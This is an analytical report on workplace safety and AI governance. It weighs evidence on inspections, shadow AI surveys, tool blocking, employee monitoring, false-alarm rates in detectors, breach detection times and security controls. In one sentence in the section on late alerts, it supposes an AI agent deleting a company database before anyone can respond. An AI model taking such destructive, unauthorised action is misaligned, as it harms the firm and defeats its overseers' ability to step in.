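Workplace safety offers a way to separate the effect of a rule from the effect of enforcing it. Every US employer covered by the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) has to follow its rules, but inspectors visit only some employers. If the visited firms later have fewer injuries than the others, the existence of the rules can't explain the difference, because the same rules apply to both groups.

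*Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 workplaces in dangerous industries that California's safety agency had picked at random for inspection with 409 similar workplaces that had not been inspected. Injuries fell by 9.4% relative to the comparison group (95% confidence interval 2.1% to 17.7%), and the cost of injuries fell by 26% (8.3% to 51.3%). The researchers found no sign that inspected firms lost sales or jobs or were more likely to close.

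The injury data came from workers' compensation claims, so the study measured real incidents, which the phishing trials did not. But it was not quite a randomized trial. According to the US Department of Labor's review, *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*, the researchers didn't have the list from which the agency drew its random sample, so they had to build a comparison group from uninspected firms in the same industry and region. Injury trends in the two groups had been similar before the inspections, which makes the comparison more credible. The department rated the evidence "moderate".

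The same team later ran a larger and cleaner test. OSHA had used a lottery to decide which of the country's most hazardous workplaces to inspect, and the researchers followed 13,251 workplaces entered in it between 2001 and 2010. Being chosen reduced serious injuries by 3% over four years, according to Arnold Ventures, the foundation that supported the work. Inspectors reached about 80% of the chosen workplaces, where the estimated reduction was 4%, or 0.8 injuries per inspection. If inspections had no effect, chance would produce a difference at least that large about 7% of the time, slightly above the usual 5% cutoff for statistical significance.

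The federal estimate is less than half the Californian one, though it falls within the earlier study's margin of error. It may be too low because about a quarter of the workplaces that lost the lottery had an inspection within the next three years anyway, which shrinks the difference between the groups. Even an effect this small could be well worth having. An inspection cost OSHA about $3,400, so the agency spent roughly $4,250 for each serious injury avoided, not counting what employers paid to fix hazards.

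An inspector can fine a firm, but also points out particular hazards and requires the firm to correct them, so the benefit of inspections may come from fear, useful advice or the repairs themselves. Scientific American's *Job Killer?* reports that Michael Toffel preferred random mandatory inspections to voluntary compliance programs. His view is reasonable, but neither study tested it by comparing the two.

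*Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), by Jodi Short and Michael Toffel, followed US industrial plants subject to the Clean Air Act, some of which had promised the regulator that they would police themselves. Plants under heavy regulatory surveillance were more likely to keep the promise, and those with a poor record were less likely to. This suggests that a voluntary program can change behavior if somebody outside the firm is watching, but that it helps less at firms with poor records, which need it most.

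A firm's closest equivalent to an OSHA inspector is an internal audit team that samples how employees actually use AI and can require a department to change its practices, though the team works for the firm it inspects.

### How many people break AI rules

Estimates of the share of workers using shadow AI range from under a tenth to more than two thirds. Claims Journal reports figures from Deloitte, Cyberhaven and Microsoft. *Companies are bringing in more AI than ever* (Hale, 2026) reports a figure from Ricoh, and *Several workers admit to using ChatGPT and similar tools secretly* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports one from PagerDuty. Netskope's *Cloud and Threat Report* (2026) uses network records from its customers.

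| Source | What it sells | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | Consulting, including on AI | UK workers who have used a tool their employer bans or would disapprove of | Almost 10% |
| Cyberhaven | Data-security software | Employees who reach AI tools through personal accounts | About 33% |
| Netskope | Network-security software | AI users who use personal AI apps | 47% |
| Ricoh | Office equipment and IT services | Workers who use unapproved tools each month | About 50% |
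| PagerDuty | Software for IT operations | Office workers who use AI at work knowing that it breaks policy | 66% |
| Microsoft | AI assistants for businesses | Unauthorized AI use | 71% |

All six companies can gain from employers' worries about AI, and the two highest figures come from companies that sell an alternative to unapproved tools or a way to manage them. PagerDuty's technology chief, responding to its survey, urged firms to steer demand toward mature platforms with governance and automation.

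Definitions probably explain as much of the range as commercial interest does. Deloitte's figure rises to about 15% if the 37% of its 25,000 respondents who had not used AI at work are excluded. Deloitte also asked about tools that the employer bans or would dislike, so a worker at a firm without a clear policy could use a personal account every day and honestly answer no. A chart heading in the same article puts the use of "unsanctioned" tools at nearly a quarter of UK workers, presumably because it includes tools that employers have neither approved nor forbidden. Deloitte's narrow definition and PagerDuty's are the most relevant to whether people obey rules, but their figures differ by a factor of more than four even among AI users.

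PagerDuty's survey, as summarized by 葉 (2026) in *職場「影子AI」普遍*, has the most detail on consequences for employees. Of the employees surveyed, 88% had shared work information with public AI systems, including 34% who had shared customer information. 53% had received an informal warning about unapproved use, and 48% had faced formal consequences. If those figures are right, both shadow AI and sanctions for it are common. That doesn't prove that sanctions fail, since some people may have stopped after a warning, and others may never have started because they saw a colleague get one.

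The same employees had excuses of the kind Siponen and Vance described. About 77% said that restrictions on AI were holding back their careers, and 72% thought they understood AI better than their company's technology team did. Some of them may be right, which makes the excuse harder to rebut.

Managers may also be more optimistic about AI risk than the staff who deal with AI every day. Heimdal, another security vendor, surveyed 1,000 IT professionals and reported in a paid press release on TechRound that 29% of US executives thought their organization had AI risk under control, compared with 7% of the mid-level staff who manage it. The gap was smaller in the UK, where the figures were 18% and 11%.

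### Bans and approved tools

Firms that want to curb shadow AI can block the tools, supply better ones or do both. Netskope's records are the best available evidence on the effects of these measures because they show what people did rather than what they remember or admit.

During 2025, the share of AI users who used personal AI apps fell from 78% to 47%, while the share with accounts managed by their employer rose from 25% to 62%. Most new users apparently went to the approved tool, but because the number of people using AI at the average organization tripled, the number using personal apps outside their employer's control still grew by about 80%. An organization that started the year with 100 AI users, 78 of them on personal apps, would have ended it with 300 users, about 141 of them on personal apps.

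The share of AI users who used both approved and unapproved tools rose from 4% to 9%. Netskope says this is because the approved tools are not yet as convenient or capable as people want. Ricoh's finding is consistent with that explanation: half of workers use unapproved tools every month, even as companies provide more AI. An approved tool makes it possible to follow the rule, but workers still have a reason to break it if the public tool is clearly better.

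The records of policy violations are harder to interpret. Detected cases of people sending sensitive data to AI apps doubled over the year, to an average of 223 a month per organization. But users tripled and prompts rose sixfold, so violations fell by about a third per user and about two thirds per prompt. Perhaps people became more careful, or newer users had less sensitive work. Netskope suspects that many violations went undetected, because half of organizations had no enforceable data-protection policy for AI apps. That is plausible, though Netskope sells such enforcement and has an interest in the claim. Weak detection would explain the falling rates only if a larger share of violations went undetected than before, for instance because use grew fastest at organizations that weren't monitoring for them.

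Nine in ten organizations in Netskope's data block at least some AI apps, and the average one is actively stopping its staff from reaching ten. Netskope judges the blocks "very effective" because the number of AI apps it tracks rose from 317 to more than 1,600 in a year, while the number in use at an average organization rose only from six to eight. This is weak evidence, because most people want one or two good chatbots and would have ignored nearly all of the new apps even without a block. A better test would compare similar firms that did and didn't block a popular tool, and count how many people switched to the approved tool, another public one or their phones.

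Personal phones are a serious gap, since an employer can't use its network to monitor what an employee types into her own phone on a mobile connection. Ailie Murray, an employment lawyer at Travers Smith, told Claims Journal that employers often lack evidence for this reason. A block can therefore make the records look better while employees still share contracts through their phones. People also get around blocks on work computers. Gloucestershire Police in England dismissed a staff member who had used AI against the force's rules and bypassed blocked sites by using personal accounts.

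David Chismon of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre said that organizations "can't hope to block connections to all possible AI tools" and recommended talking openly with staff about the tools they want and setting clear limits on their use. Vendors tend to favor enforcement. Matthias Haas, technology chief of IGEL, which sells software for securing work computers, argued in SC Media UK's *Shadow AI use creates security gaps, requiring technical enforcement* that policies work only when firms can see which AI services people use and control access to them. The two positions are compatible, but the evidence on approved tools fits Chismon's advice a little better. It also fits the ranking by Albarracín and colleagues, in which making the right behavior easier to adopt changed behavior more than sanctions did.

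### A rule, a ban and an exception

In the summer of 2025, Madhu Gottumukkala, acting director of the federal cybersecurity agency CISA, put agency documents into ChatGPT, as Politico first reported. The incident is a useful test of the four conditions because most of them seemed to hold. As head of the agency, he presumably knew the rules, and he could have followed them by using DHSChat, the Department of Homeland Security's own chatbot.

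Department policy also calls for an investigation when someone exposes sensitive documents, with penalties ranging from retraining to the loss of a security clearance, according to TechRepublic's *Trump's Acting Cyber Chief Allegedly Leaked Data to ChatGPT* (2026). But Gottumukkala was the most senior political official at his agency, so his subordinates would have found it hard to refuse him a tool and harder still to discipline him. Three officials said he had asked for access soon after he arrived in May. One official accused him of pressuring the agency into granting access and then misusing it.

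CISA says that the exception was authorized and temporary, and that he used ChatGPT "with DHS controls in place". If so, using the tool broke no rule, and the remaining question is whether the permission covered documents marked "for official use only". In his letter, Grassley asked what the permission was meant to cover, how extensive the use actually was, and whether anyone had tried to get OpenAI to remove the documents.

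Heimdal cites the case in a press release as an example of a use policy failing to prevent an upload, but it is at least as much an example of a technical block that worked until someone senior enough asked for an exception. An organization can't avoid all exceptions, but it can record what each one covers, set an end date, and require approval from someone who does not report to the applicant.

### The missing trial

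No published study appears to have randomly assigned employees or firms to an AI usage policy and compared their later behavior with that of others. The surveys and network records describe workplaces where policies, courses, blocks and new tools all arrived at about the same time.

Such a trial would not be especially difficult. Many firms introduce an approved chatbot one department at a time, and could choose the order at random. They could then use network logs to compare how much sensitive data went to public chatbots from staff who had the approved tool and from staff still waiting for it, with everyone under the same written rule. They could also spot-check randomly chosen departments to see whether the rule works better when someone enforces it.

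Violations are frequent enough to measure in a trial. In Netskope's data, an average of 3% of AI users break a data policy each month. A trial that assigned individuals would need about 3,800 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a fall from 3% to 2%. One that assigned whole departments would need more. A large employer or a few medium-sized ones could supply enough people. The logs would miss uploads from personal phones, so the researchers would also need to survey both groups anonymously to check whether the uploads had stopped or only moved to those phones.

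## Does monitoring prevent incidents?

Monitoring can prevent harm through deterrence or detection. Deterrence works only if people know that someone is watching and care about it. For example, an employee who knows that her firm checks what she sends to chatbots may decide not to paste in a supplier contract. If she pastes it in anyway, or if a thief is using her account, detection may allow someone to step in. Detection works even on people who don't know about the monitoring, but software has to pick the right events out of a very large number, and someone has to act on them in time.

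### Theft in restaurants

Some of the best field evidence on deterrence comes from American restaurants. In *Cleaning House*, Pierce, Snow and McAfee (2013) studied 392 locations of five chains that installed Restaurant Guard, software that looks for signs of theft in sales records. In the most common trick, a waiter takes a customer's money for a drink, moves the drink to the bill of a new customer who has ordered the same thing, and keeps the first customer's payment. The software sent managers a weekly report naming the waiters responsible for the most obvious cases.

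Installation dates depended on the vendor team's schedule and apparently not on how much theft a restaurant had, so the researchers could compare restaurants that already had the software with others that were still waiting. The vendor also ran the software on older records, which showed how much theft it would have flagged before managers received any reports.

Detected theft fell by 22%, or $24 a week per restaurant. The reduction grew from $7 a week in the first month to $48 in the third, so it was probably more than a brief reaction to the new software. Revenue rose by $2,975 a week, or about 7%, over a hundred times the fall in detected theft. Waiters who could no longer steal may have worked harder for tips, or the software may have stopped far more theft than it could detect.

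Few managers fired anyone. Accusations cause resentment, and firing every thief would have meant replacing a large share of the staff. Most managers seem to have announced the software or let word of it get around. The journal version of the study, *Cleaning House* (2015), attributes the improvement mainly to changes in behavior rather than staff turnover. This fits Nagin's conclusion that the likelihood of being caught deters people more than the severity of the punishment.

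The study measured losses, so it is closer to real incidents than any of the phishing trials. But it counted only the six kinds of theft that the software can recognize. Revenue rose, so waiters probably didn't just find other ways to hide sales, but revenue wouldn't show whether they took more food home.

### Hand washing in hospitals

The effect of monitoring can also fade. *Motivating Process Compliance Through Individual Electronic Monitoring* (Staats, Dai and colleagues, 2017) followed 71 hospital units for up to three and a half years. Caregivers wore badges that recorded when they used a sanitizer dispenser. Before the badges, they used dispensers 28.4 times a day per bed, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *Hospital Hand-Washing*. This rose to 46 at launch, while staff without badges didn't change their habits. Use kept rising until the twentieth month and then declined. After three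 years it had returned to its first-month level, still well above what it was before the badges.

Nine units later stopped monitoring individuals, and Staats and colleagues found that hand hygiene there fell below its level before the badges. UCLA Anderson Review reports a fall from 35 to 28.4 uses a day, but 28.4 is also its starting figure for the whole study, so one of the two may be a mistake. Hengchen Dai, one of the researchers, suggested in WashU's *What studying hand-washing is teaching about compliance* that monitoring had replaced caregivers' own reasons for washing their hands, leaving them with neither motive when it stopped. The team had no data on motives, however. Nine units is also a small sample, and hospitals that gave up on the system may have differed from the rest in other ways.

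Units that already had good hand hygiene gained the most from monitoring. Similarly, among industrial plants that promised to police themselves, those with poor records were less likely to keep the promise. An employer that starts logging prompts because its staff are careless may therefore benefit less than a more careful firm would.

### What the meta-analyses add

Averages across many studies are much less encouraging. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers* (Ravid, White and colleagues, 2020) combined 73 samples totaling 17,512 people. *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees' job satisfaction, stress, performance* (Siegel, König and Lazar, 2022) combined 70 samples, many of them probably also in the first. Both express the link between monitoring and an outcome as a correlation, where 0 means no link and 1 or −1 means a perfect one.

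| Outcome | Ravid and colleagues (95% interval) | Siegel and colleagues (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | 0.05 (−0.01 to 0.12) | −0.01 (−0.06 to 0.03) |
| Stress | 0.19 (0.15 to 0.23) | 0.11 (0.05 to 0.17) |
| Job satisfaction | −0.02 (−0.12 to 0.08) | −0.10 (−0.16 to −0.04) |
| Rule-breaking and other counterproductive behavior | — | 0.09 (0.02 to 0.16) |

On average, monitoring makes people slightly more stressed and improves their performance little, if at all. Monitored employees also break slightly more rules, which seems to contradict the restaurant study.

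The result on rule-breaking is weak evidence that monitoring backfires. It comes from 11 samples, all but one from outside the laboratory, in which employees or their coworkers reported the misbehavior. Employers may monitor more closely where people already misbehave. "Counterproductive behavior" also ranges from surfing the web to humiliating a colleague, and monitoring could provoke some of it while preventing the act it targets.

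Siegel and colleagues excluded studies of hand hygiene because it is a single, well-defined behavior, unlike most work. Their average is therefore a poor guide to monitoring that targets one act, as in the restaurants and hospitals. Checking for confidential files sent to public chatbots is fairly similar to those cases, while software that records everything an employee does all day is more like what the meta-analyses cover.

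It may also matter whether the employer gives a reason for monitoring. Ravid and colleagues found that monitoring had a correlation of 0.16 with performance when it was for administrative or safety purposes, and −0.07 when employers gave no purpose, although the second figure could easily be zero. Siegel and colleagues found no clear difference by purpose. Still, explaining the monitoring takes little effort, and people have to know about it anyway for it to deter them.

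Monitoring evidently didn't deter Gottumukkala at CISA, perhaps because he thought his exception covered the uploads. It also doesn't deter an employee who doesn't realize a document is confidential, or a foreign hacker who expects never to face a court. In such cases the organization has to rely on detection.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose people and software at a large firm interact with AI tools a million times a day, and ten of those interactions are harmful. The firm has a very good detector, which catches 95% of harmful interactions and wrongly flags only 0.1% of harmless ones.

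| | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| All interactions | 10 | 999,990 |
| Flagged | 9.5 | about 1,000 |
| Not flagged | 0.5 | about 998,990 |

On an average day the detector raises about 1,010 alarms, and 9.5 of them are real. That is 0.94%, or roughly one in 106. In general, if *p* is the share of interactions that are harmful, *c* the share of those that the detector catches, and *f* the share of harmless ones that it flags, then

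share of alarms that are real = (*p* × *c*) / (*p* × *c* + (1 − *p*) × *f*)

The result is poor because harmful interactions are rare. If 1% of interactions were harmful, about 91% of the same detector's alarms would be real.

Catching more of the harmful interactions hardly helps. Even if the detector caught all ten, 99% of its alarms would still be false. The false-alarm rate matters far more, and for half of the alarms to be real, the detector could flag only about one in 105,000 harmless interactions.

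If each alarm takes five minutes to check, 1,010 of them take 84 hours, a full day's work for ten or eleven people. About one alarm in a hundred would be real, and the people checking them would probably get careless. A smaller firm with 20,000 interactions a day would have the same share of false alarms, but only about 20 alarms a day in total. One person could check those in under two hours and would find a real one about once a week.

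### Adding a second stage

A firm can improve on this by checking the flagged interactions again with something more selective. Suppose the second check keeps 90% of the real alarms and only 1% of the false ones:

| | Real alarms | False alarms | Share real |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the first stage | 9.5 | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| After the second stage | 8.6 | 10 | 46% |

About 19 alarms remain, which take an hour and a half to review, and nearly half of them are real. The second check can use a slow, expensive reviewer, such as a larger AI model or a specialist, because it covers only a thousand interactions instead of a million. The same calculation applies when AI developers screen what people ask their models.

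The second stage also makes the firm miss about 1.4 harmful interactions a day instead of 0.5. The improvement depends on the two checks making different mistakes. If both tend to flag any prompt that mentions a contract, the second might keep 20% of the false alarms rather than 1%. That would leave about 200, and only 4% of all alarms would be real.

The makers of Restaurant Guard set the software to miss most theft rather than risk accusing an honest waiter. It flagged only $108 of theft a week at an average restaurant, which managers thought was a small part of the losses. Theft still fell. A detector that misses a lot can deter people who don't know what it misses, but it is much less useful for catching an intruder.

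Combining alarms can help too. A login from a new country or a large download is usually harmless on its own, but both from one account within an hour deserve a look. The *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) from Mandiant, a Google-owned company that investigates computer break-ins, recommends that security teams look for such combinations instead of reviewing alerts one at a time.

### How organizations find out about breaches

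In the attacks that Mandiant investigated in 2025, the victim found the first evidence itself 52% of the time, up from 43% a year earlier. An outsider told the victim in 34% of cases, and the attackers did so in the other 14%. In ransomware cases, where attackers have to contact the victim to demand money, the victim most often learned of the attack from them (44%).

The median intrusion went undetected for 14 days, up from 11 in 2024 but down from 146 in 2015, according to the security news site Fixed Intel. The median was nine days when the victim found the intrusion and 25 when an outsider reported it, according to an article on longform.social. It was 122 days for espionage and for North Koreans hired as remote IT workers under false identities.

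IBM's figures are much higher. Its 2026 study of 602 breached organizations found that they took an average of 183 days to identify a breach and another 64 to contain it, according to SecureWorld's *2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026). The two sources may still be consistent, because they studied different organizations and Mandiant reports a median while IBM reports a mean. A few breaches that stay hidden for years raise a mean a lot but barely affect a median.

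Breaches that lasted less than 200 days cost an average of $4.32 million in the IBM study, compared with $5.65 million for longer ones. SecureWorld attributes almost all of the difference to speed, which goes too far because large, complicated breaches take longer to contain and would cost more anyway. The total also includes the cost of detecting and investigating the breach, so a longer search almost always raises it.

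Neither source can show how often monitoring prevents an incident. An intrusion that a security team stops within minutes rarely becomes a Mandiant investigation, so the figures leave out many of monitoring's successes. They also leave out breaches nobody has found yet. All the organizations in the figures did learn of a serious attack, but about half of them heard about it from somebody else.

There are few good figures on how many alerts go unread. Security teams can count the alerts they closed without investigating, but they can't tell how many of those mattered unless harm shows up later.

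### What prompt logs and data-loss filters see

An employer can monitor AI use at several points. A company account with a chatbot provider may let the employer log prompts, uploaded files and answers. A data-loss filter on the employee's computer, in the browser or on the company's network inspects outgoing data and can raise an alert or block the transfer. It typically looks for recognizable patterns such as card numbers, labels such as "confidential", or passages that match documents the company has registered. In the IANS survey, fewer than a third of organizations used either logging or data-loss filters for AI.

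How much they see depends on which account and device the employee uses:

| What the employee does with the contract | Log of the approved tool | Data-loss filter on the work computer |
|---|---|---|
| Uploads it to the approved chatbot | Records it | Can flag or block it |
| Uploads it to a public chatbot from a personal account | Misses it | Can flag or block it if it covers that site |
| Retypes the main terms in her own words | Records it only in the approved tool | Will probably miss it |
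| Photographs it and uploads it from her phone | Misses it | Misses it |

According to a summary of Verizon's 2026 breach report by Passwork, which sells password-management software, 67% of employees use AI tools through personal accounts. A firm that checks only its approved chatbot's logs could therefore see very little of what its staff do with AI.

The same Verizon report is also widely quoted as showing that the use of shadow AI tripled in a year to 45% of employees. Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) describes the figure as the use of unapproved tools. But NeoGuard's *Verizon DBIR 2026*, a blog post for small businesses, describes it as regular use of AI on company devices, which could include approved tools. Until it is clear which description is right, the 45% is a doubtful measure of how much AI use the logs miss.

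Data-loss filters can also raise too many alerts even when most are correct. Harmonic Security found sensitive information in 4.4% of the prompts it sampled. If the detector from the earlier example looked for sensitive information in a million such prompts, it would raise nearly 43,000 alerts, and 98% would be correct. But presumably hardly any would matter, and the firm would still have to find the few that do, such as one about a contract whose leak would break a promise to a supplier. It could use a second stage for this too, or set the filter to look only for its most sensitive documents.

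Some harmful exchanges look normal in a log. If a chatbot gives an employee a wrong figure and she puts it in a bid, the log contains an ordinary question and a plausible answer. No filter for confidential data would flag the exchange, although someone who already suspects an error can use the log to trace it.

No one seems to have measured whether prompt logging or data-loss filters reduce AI incidents. A firm could measure deterrence with a trial like the one proposed for approved chatbots, first running the filter silently and then announcing it to one department at a time.

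### When an alert comes too late

Detection prevents harm only if someone can notice the problem and respond before the harm is done. That is rarely possible when an employee pastes a contract into an AI tool. An AI agent can also delete a database before a person can open an alert, and the damage then depends mostly on whether the firm has a backup.

Criminals are also getting faster. Often one group breaks in and another uses the access, for example to install ransomware. Mandiant reports that the median time between the break-in and the second group's access fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. An alert can still help, because the second group may need hours to do its damage, but nobody can read it before the handover. In a blog post on the report, Kutscher (2026), a Mandiant executive, advises security teams to treat routine malware alerts as high priority. That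 is sensible for a team with 20 alerts a day, but a team with 1,000, nearly all false, can't treat them all as urgent and would have to let software isolate the affected computer without waiting for a person.

Attacks can go undetected for longer than organizations keep their logs. Intrusions that used a program called BRICKSTORM went undetected for an average of 393 days, while many organizations keep logs for only 90. By the time they discover the intrusion, they can no longer tell how the attacker got in or what was stolen. Prompt logs have the same limit, but keeping them longer adds a risk, because a year of staff prompts contains confidential material worth stealing.

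To prevent leaks, the filter could block uploads instead of reporting them, but its mistakes would then interrupt people's work. If employees each send 100 prompts a day, a filter that wrongly stops 0.1% of harmless prompts will interrupt each of them about once every ten working days. Most people would put up with that, but someone with a meeting in ten minutes might send the prompt from her phone instead.

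## How do the three controls compare with technical safeguards?

A factory can tell workers to keep their hands out of a press, or it can fit a guard that stops the press when a hand is inside. Safety specialists usually prefer the guard. CDC's *Hierarchy of Controls*, from the US public-health agency, ranks the options from most to least effective:

1. Elimination: remove the hazard, for example by changing a process so that nobody needs a sharp tool.
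2. Substitution: use something safer, such as plant-based ink in place of solvent-based ink.
3. Engineering controls: put a barrier between people and the hazard, such as a machine guard.
4. Administrative controls: change how people work, through training, job rotation or rest breaks.
5. Personal protective equipment: give people gloves or goggles.

Instruction ranks low because it takes constant effort from workers and supervisors, while a machine guard protects even someone who is tired or in a hurry. According to the CDC, the best engineering controls need little action from the user, are hard to tamper with and don't make the work harder. The lower levels are still useful while a firm installs something better, or when nothing better exists.

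Staff training, usage policies and monitoring that relies on people to read alerts belong to the fourth level, while most technical safeguards belong to the third.

### How good is the evidence for the ranking?

*Safety interventions for the prevention of accidents at work* (Dyreborg, Lipscomb and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 100 studies published up to 2015. It found that engineering controls prevented more injuries than other approaches, especially when workers didn't have to decide whether to use them. Some of its estimates are below, as odds ratios, where a figure under 1 means fewer injuries.

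| Measure | Odds ratio for injury | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Engineering controls, non-randomized studies, up to a year | 0.28 | 0.10 to 0.75 |
| Engineering controls, randomized evidence, up to a year | 0.72 | 0.29 to 1.83 |
| Teaching to raise awareness, up to a year | 0.90 | 0.56 to 1.46 |
| 15-minute sessions on using box cutters safely | 0.91 | 0.39 to 2.12 |
| Nearly eight hours of driver training, after two years | 0.60 | 0.43 to 0.83 |
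| Enforcement of safety laws, after three years or more | 0.96 | 0.93 to 0.98 |

The evidence supports ranking engineering above instruction, but less firmly than the list suggests. The randomized result in the second row is compatible with no benefit. Few studies tested administrative controls other than training, and Dyreborg and colleagues judged that evidence insufficient. The driver training also worked well, but it gave people hours of practice at one specific task, which is very different from a general course on being careful.

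A rule can work too. At one Norwegian metalworking site, management made eye protection compulsory, gave two warnings and then fired anyone who still refused. Eye injuries fell from 6.09 to 0.42 per million working hours and stayed low for ten years. There was no comparison group, but the fall is too large to dismiss. This measure combined the bottom two levels of the hierarchy. It probably helped that supervisors could easily see who was wearing goggles. Rules about AI lack this advantage when staff use their phones, because the employer can't see what they type.

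Liberati, Peerally and Dixon-Woods (2017), in *Learning from high risk industries may not be straightforward*, argue against using the hierarchy in health care. They classified 42 safety measures that teams at four British hospitals had planned, and 35 were administrative. That could mean hospitals choose weak measures, but Liberati and colleagues think the categories are too crude, since "training" can mean a lecture or a realistic team exercise. They also think a measure's success depends on how well it fits the problem. If staff don't know how to do a procedure, teaching them may help more than new equipment. Their point about fit is a good one, but the study didn't measure whether any of the 42 measures worked, so it can't show that the ranking is wrong.

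### Which security controls go with fewer incidents?

*Evidence-based cybersecurity policy*, by Daniel Woods and Sezaneh Seymour, is the nearest equivalent for computer security. The 18 studies it covers, 11 from industry and 7 from universities, relate 128 variables to outcomes such as insurance claims and infected devices. Their measures differed too much to average, so Woods and Seymour looked for controls that repeatedly ranked near the top.

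Reducing the attack surface, which is all the points where an attacker might get in, came first. A firm can do this by closing unused network connections or turning off risky features. Installing security updates quickly came second. In one insurer's data, the strongest warning sign was using software that its maker no longer updates, which was associated with 3.69 times the odds of a claim.

Training may rank lower partly because it is hard to observe. Researchers can find old software by scanning a firm's network from outside, but they can't see its training courses, so few of the studies covered training.

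One that did is Marsh McLennan's *Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments* (2023). Marsh McLennan, an insurance broker, compared firms' answers to a security questionnaire with their claims from November 2020 to November 2021. For each question it calculated a "signal strength":

signal strength = share of firms with an incident among those that answered no / share among those that answered yes

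A signal strength of 2 means that firms without the control had incidents twice as often. Incidents include events that firms reported to their insurer but that caused no insured loss.

| Control | What firms said they did | Signal strength | Firms answering yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardening | Use tools that enforce standard security settings | 5.58 | 96% |
| Privileged access management | Manage administrator rights on staff computers with dedicated software | 2.92 | 35% |
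| Endpoint monitoring | Run advanced security software on computers | 2.23 | 82% |
| Training | Send staff simulated phishing at least once a year | 1.76 | 89% |
| Multi-factor authentication | Require it for remote access, administrator accounts and critical data | 1.44 | Not given |

The table only partly supports the hierarchy. Other technical safeguards rank at the top, well above training, but multi-factor authentication ranks last. The training figure is about phishing tests, so it is weak evidence about courses.

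The figure for hardening is also less reliable than it looks. Since 9.6% of all firms had an incident, a signal strength of 5.58 implies a rate of about 8% among firms that enforced standard settings and 45% among those that didn't. Only 4% of firms didn't enforce them, and a firm without such a basic tool probably lacks many other things as well.

### How well-run firms distort the comparison

Marsh McLennan looked at each control in isolation, ignoring what else a firm did. That can make a useless control look effective. Suppose phishing tests do nothing, but well-run firms are more likely to use them and also have fewer incidents for other reasons:

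| | Well-run firms | Badly run firms | All firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| With phishing tests | 18 incidents at 450 firms (4%) | 40 at 250 (16%) | 58 at 700 (8.3%) |
| Without phishing tests | 2 incidents at 50 firms (4%) | 40 at 250 (16%) | 42 at 300 (14%) |

Within each type of firm, the tests make no difference. Across all firms, the signal strength is 14 divided by 8.3, or about 1.7, almost the same as Marsh McLennan's real figure of 1.76 for training. The real figure could therefore arise even if phishing tests were useless, though this doesn't prove that they are. The same doubt applies to hardening and every other control in the table.

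Two odd results suggest that this worry is justified. Fixing "high severity" software flaws within a week had a signal strength of 2.19, compared with 1.57 for fixing the more dangerous "critical" flaws that fast. Only 24% of firms fixed high-severity flaws within a week, so this measure probably identifies unusually diligent firms. Requiring multi-factor authentication for administrator accounts had a signal strength of 0.85, meaning that firms with this protection had slightly more incidents, though the protection is unlikely to have caused them.

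Engineers can explain how hardening stops attacks, which is a good reason to believe it works, but we can't tell from the explanation whether the effect is 5.58 or 1.5.

### The evidence in favor of training

Training did better in Marsh McLennan's next report, ranking fourth behind hardening, security software on computers, and logging and monitoring, according to Marsh's *Incident response planning emerges as a key cybersecurity control* (2025). Help Net Security's *Cybersecurity signals* (2025) reports that up-to-date training content and realistic phishing tests were more strongly linked to good outcomes than the number of training sessions was.

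Woods and Seymour also cite a 2023 IBM study of the cost of breaches. Of the 26 factors studied, employee training was associated with the second-largest saving, after building security into software development. Training might therefore limit the damage from breaches even if it prevents few of them, perhaps because staff report problems sooner.

These findings deserve weight because they concern real incidents, which the phishing trials didn't count. But only the trials used random assignment. One result in the 2025 report again suggests that well-run firms differ from others in many ways. Organizations that regularly rehearsed their response to a breach were 13% less likely to have a serious cyber incident. Rehearsing mostly helps after a break-in, so it isn't obvious why it would prevent one. Marsh's explanation is that planning leads firms to improve their other controls. Firms careful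 enough to rehearse may also have been safer already.

*The Utility of Information Security Training and Education on Cybersecurity Incidents* (2021), by Kweon and colleagues, is the largest study to favor training. It compared training time, the number of people trained and the use of outside trainers with the number of security incidents at 7,089 Korean organizations. Organizations with more training had fewer incidents.

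*An Empirical Study of Relationship between Information Security Investment and Information Security Incidents* (Lee and Chai, 2018) probably used the same survey, since it also covered 7,089 Korean firms. It too found fewer incidents at firms that spent more on training, and at firms that regularly tested their systems for weaknesses. But firms that spent more on security products, or that monitored their systems, reported more incidents.

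Firms that monitor probably report more break-ins because they notice more of them, not because monitoring causes them. Lee and Chai suggest that firms buy security products after an incident, which would also explain the result. This is plausible, but if incidents can affect what firms buy, the link between training and incidents may not be a simple effect of training either. Firms that spend heavily on training may also have been less at risk to begin with.

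The incident counts were also very uneven. In Lee and Chai's data, 96.5% of firms reported no incidents, while a single firm reported 1,008, about 40% of the total. A few firms can therefore strongly influence the result. Kweon and colleagues used Poisson regression, which assumes much less uneven counts and, unless researchers correct for this, makes findings look more certain than they are. Lee and Chai used a method better suited to such data and still found the link with training, which is somewhat reassuring.

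The results for written policies were contradictory. Firms with a formal security policy reported fewer incidents than firms without one across the whole sample, but more incidents when the comparison was limited to the 250 firms that had at least one incident.

### Who produces the figures

Marsh McLennan earns money by arranging insurance and advising firms on risk, so it benefits when clients think their answers to security questions matter. That interest doesn't clearly favor either training or hardening. Woods and Seymour's review relies heavily on insurers and uses data from Coalition, a cyber insurer. Both worked at Coalition by the time the Geneva Association (2026) listed them as contributors to an industry report.

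Woods and Seymour acknowledge that companies are unlikely to publish evidence against their own products, but they find it reassuring that the two top-ranked controls are mostly routine work that an IT team can do with free guidance. This is a fair point, and an insurer also loses money if it recommends controls that don't prevent claims, so its interests are closer to its customers' than a training vendor's are.

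### Why a login that stops 99% of attacks barely shows up across firms

The case for multi-factor authentication is very strong for individual accounts. *How effective is multifactor authentication at deterring cyberattacks?* (Meyer, Burt and colleagues, 2023) examined business accounts on Microsoft's login service between April and September 2022. Specialists reviewed a sample of suspicious accounts, and the researchers used the results to estimate that attackers had taken over 1.0071% of accounts without multi-factor authentication and 0.0079% of accounts with it, a 99.2% reduction.

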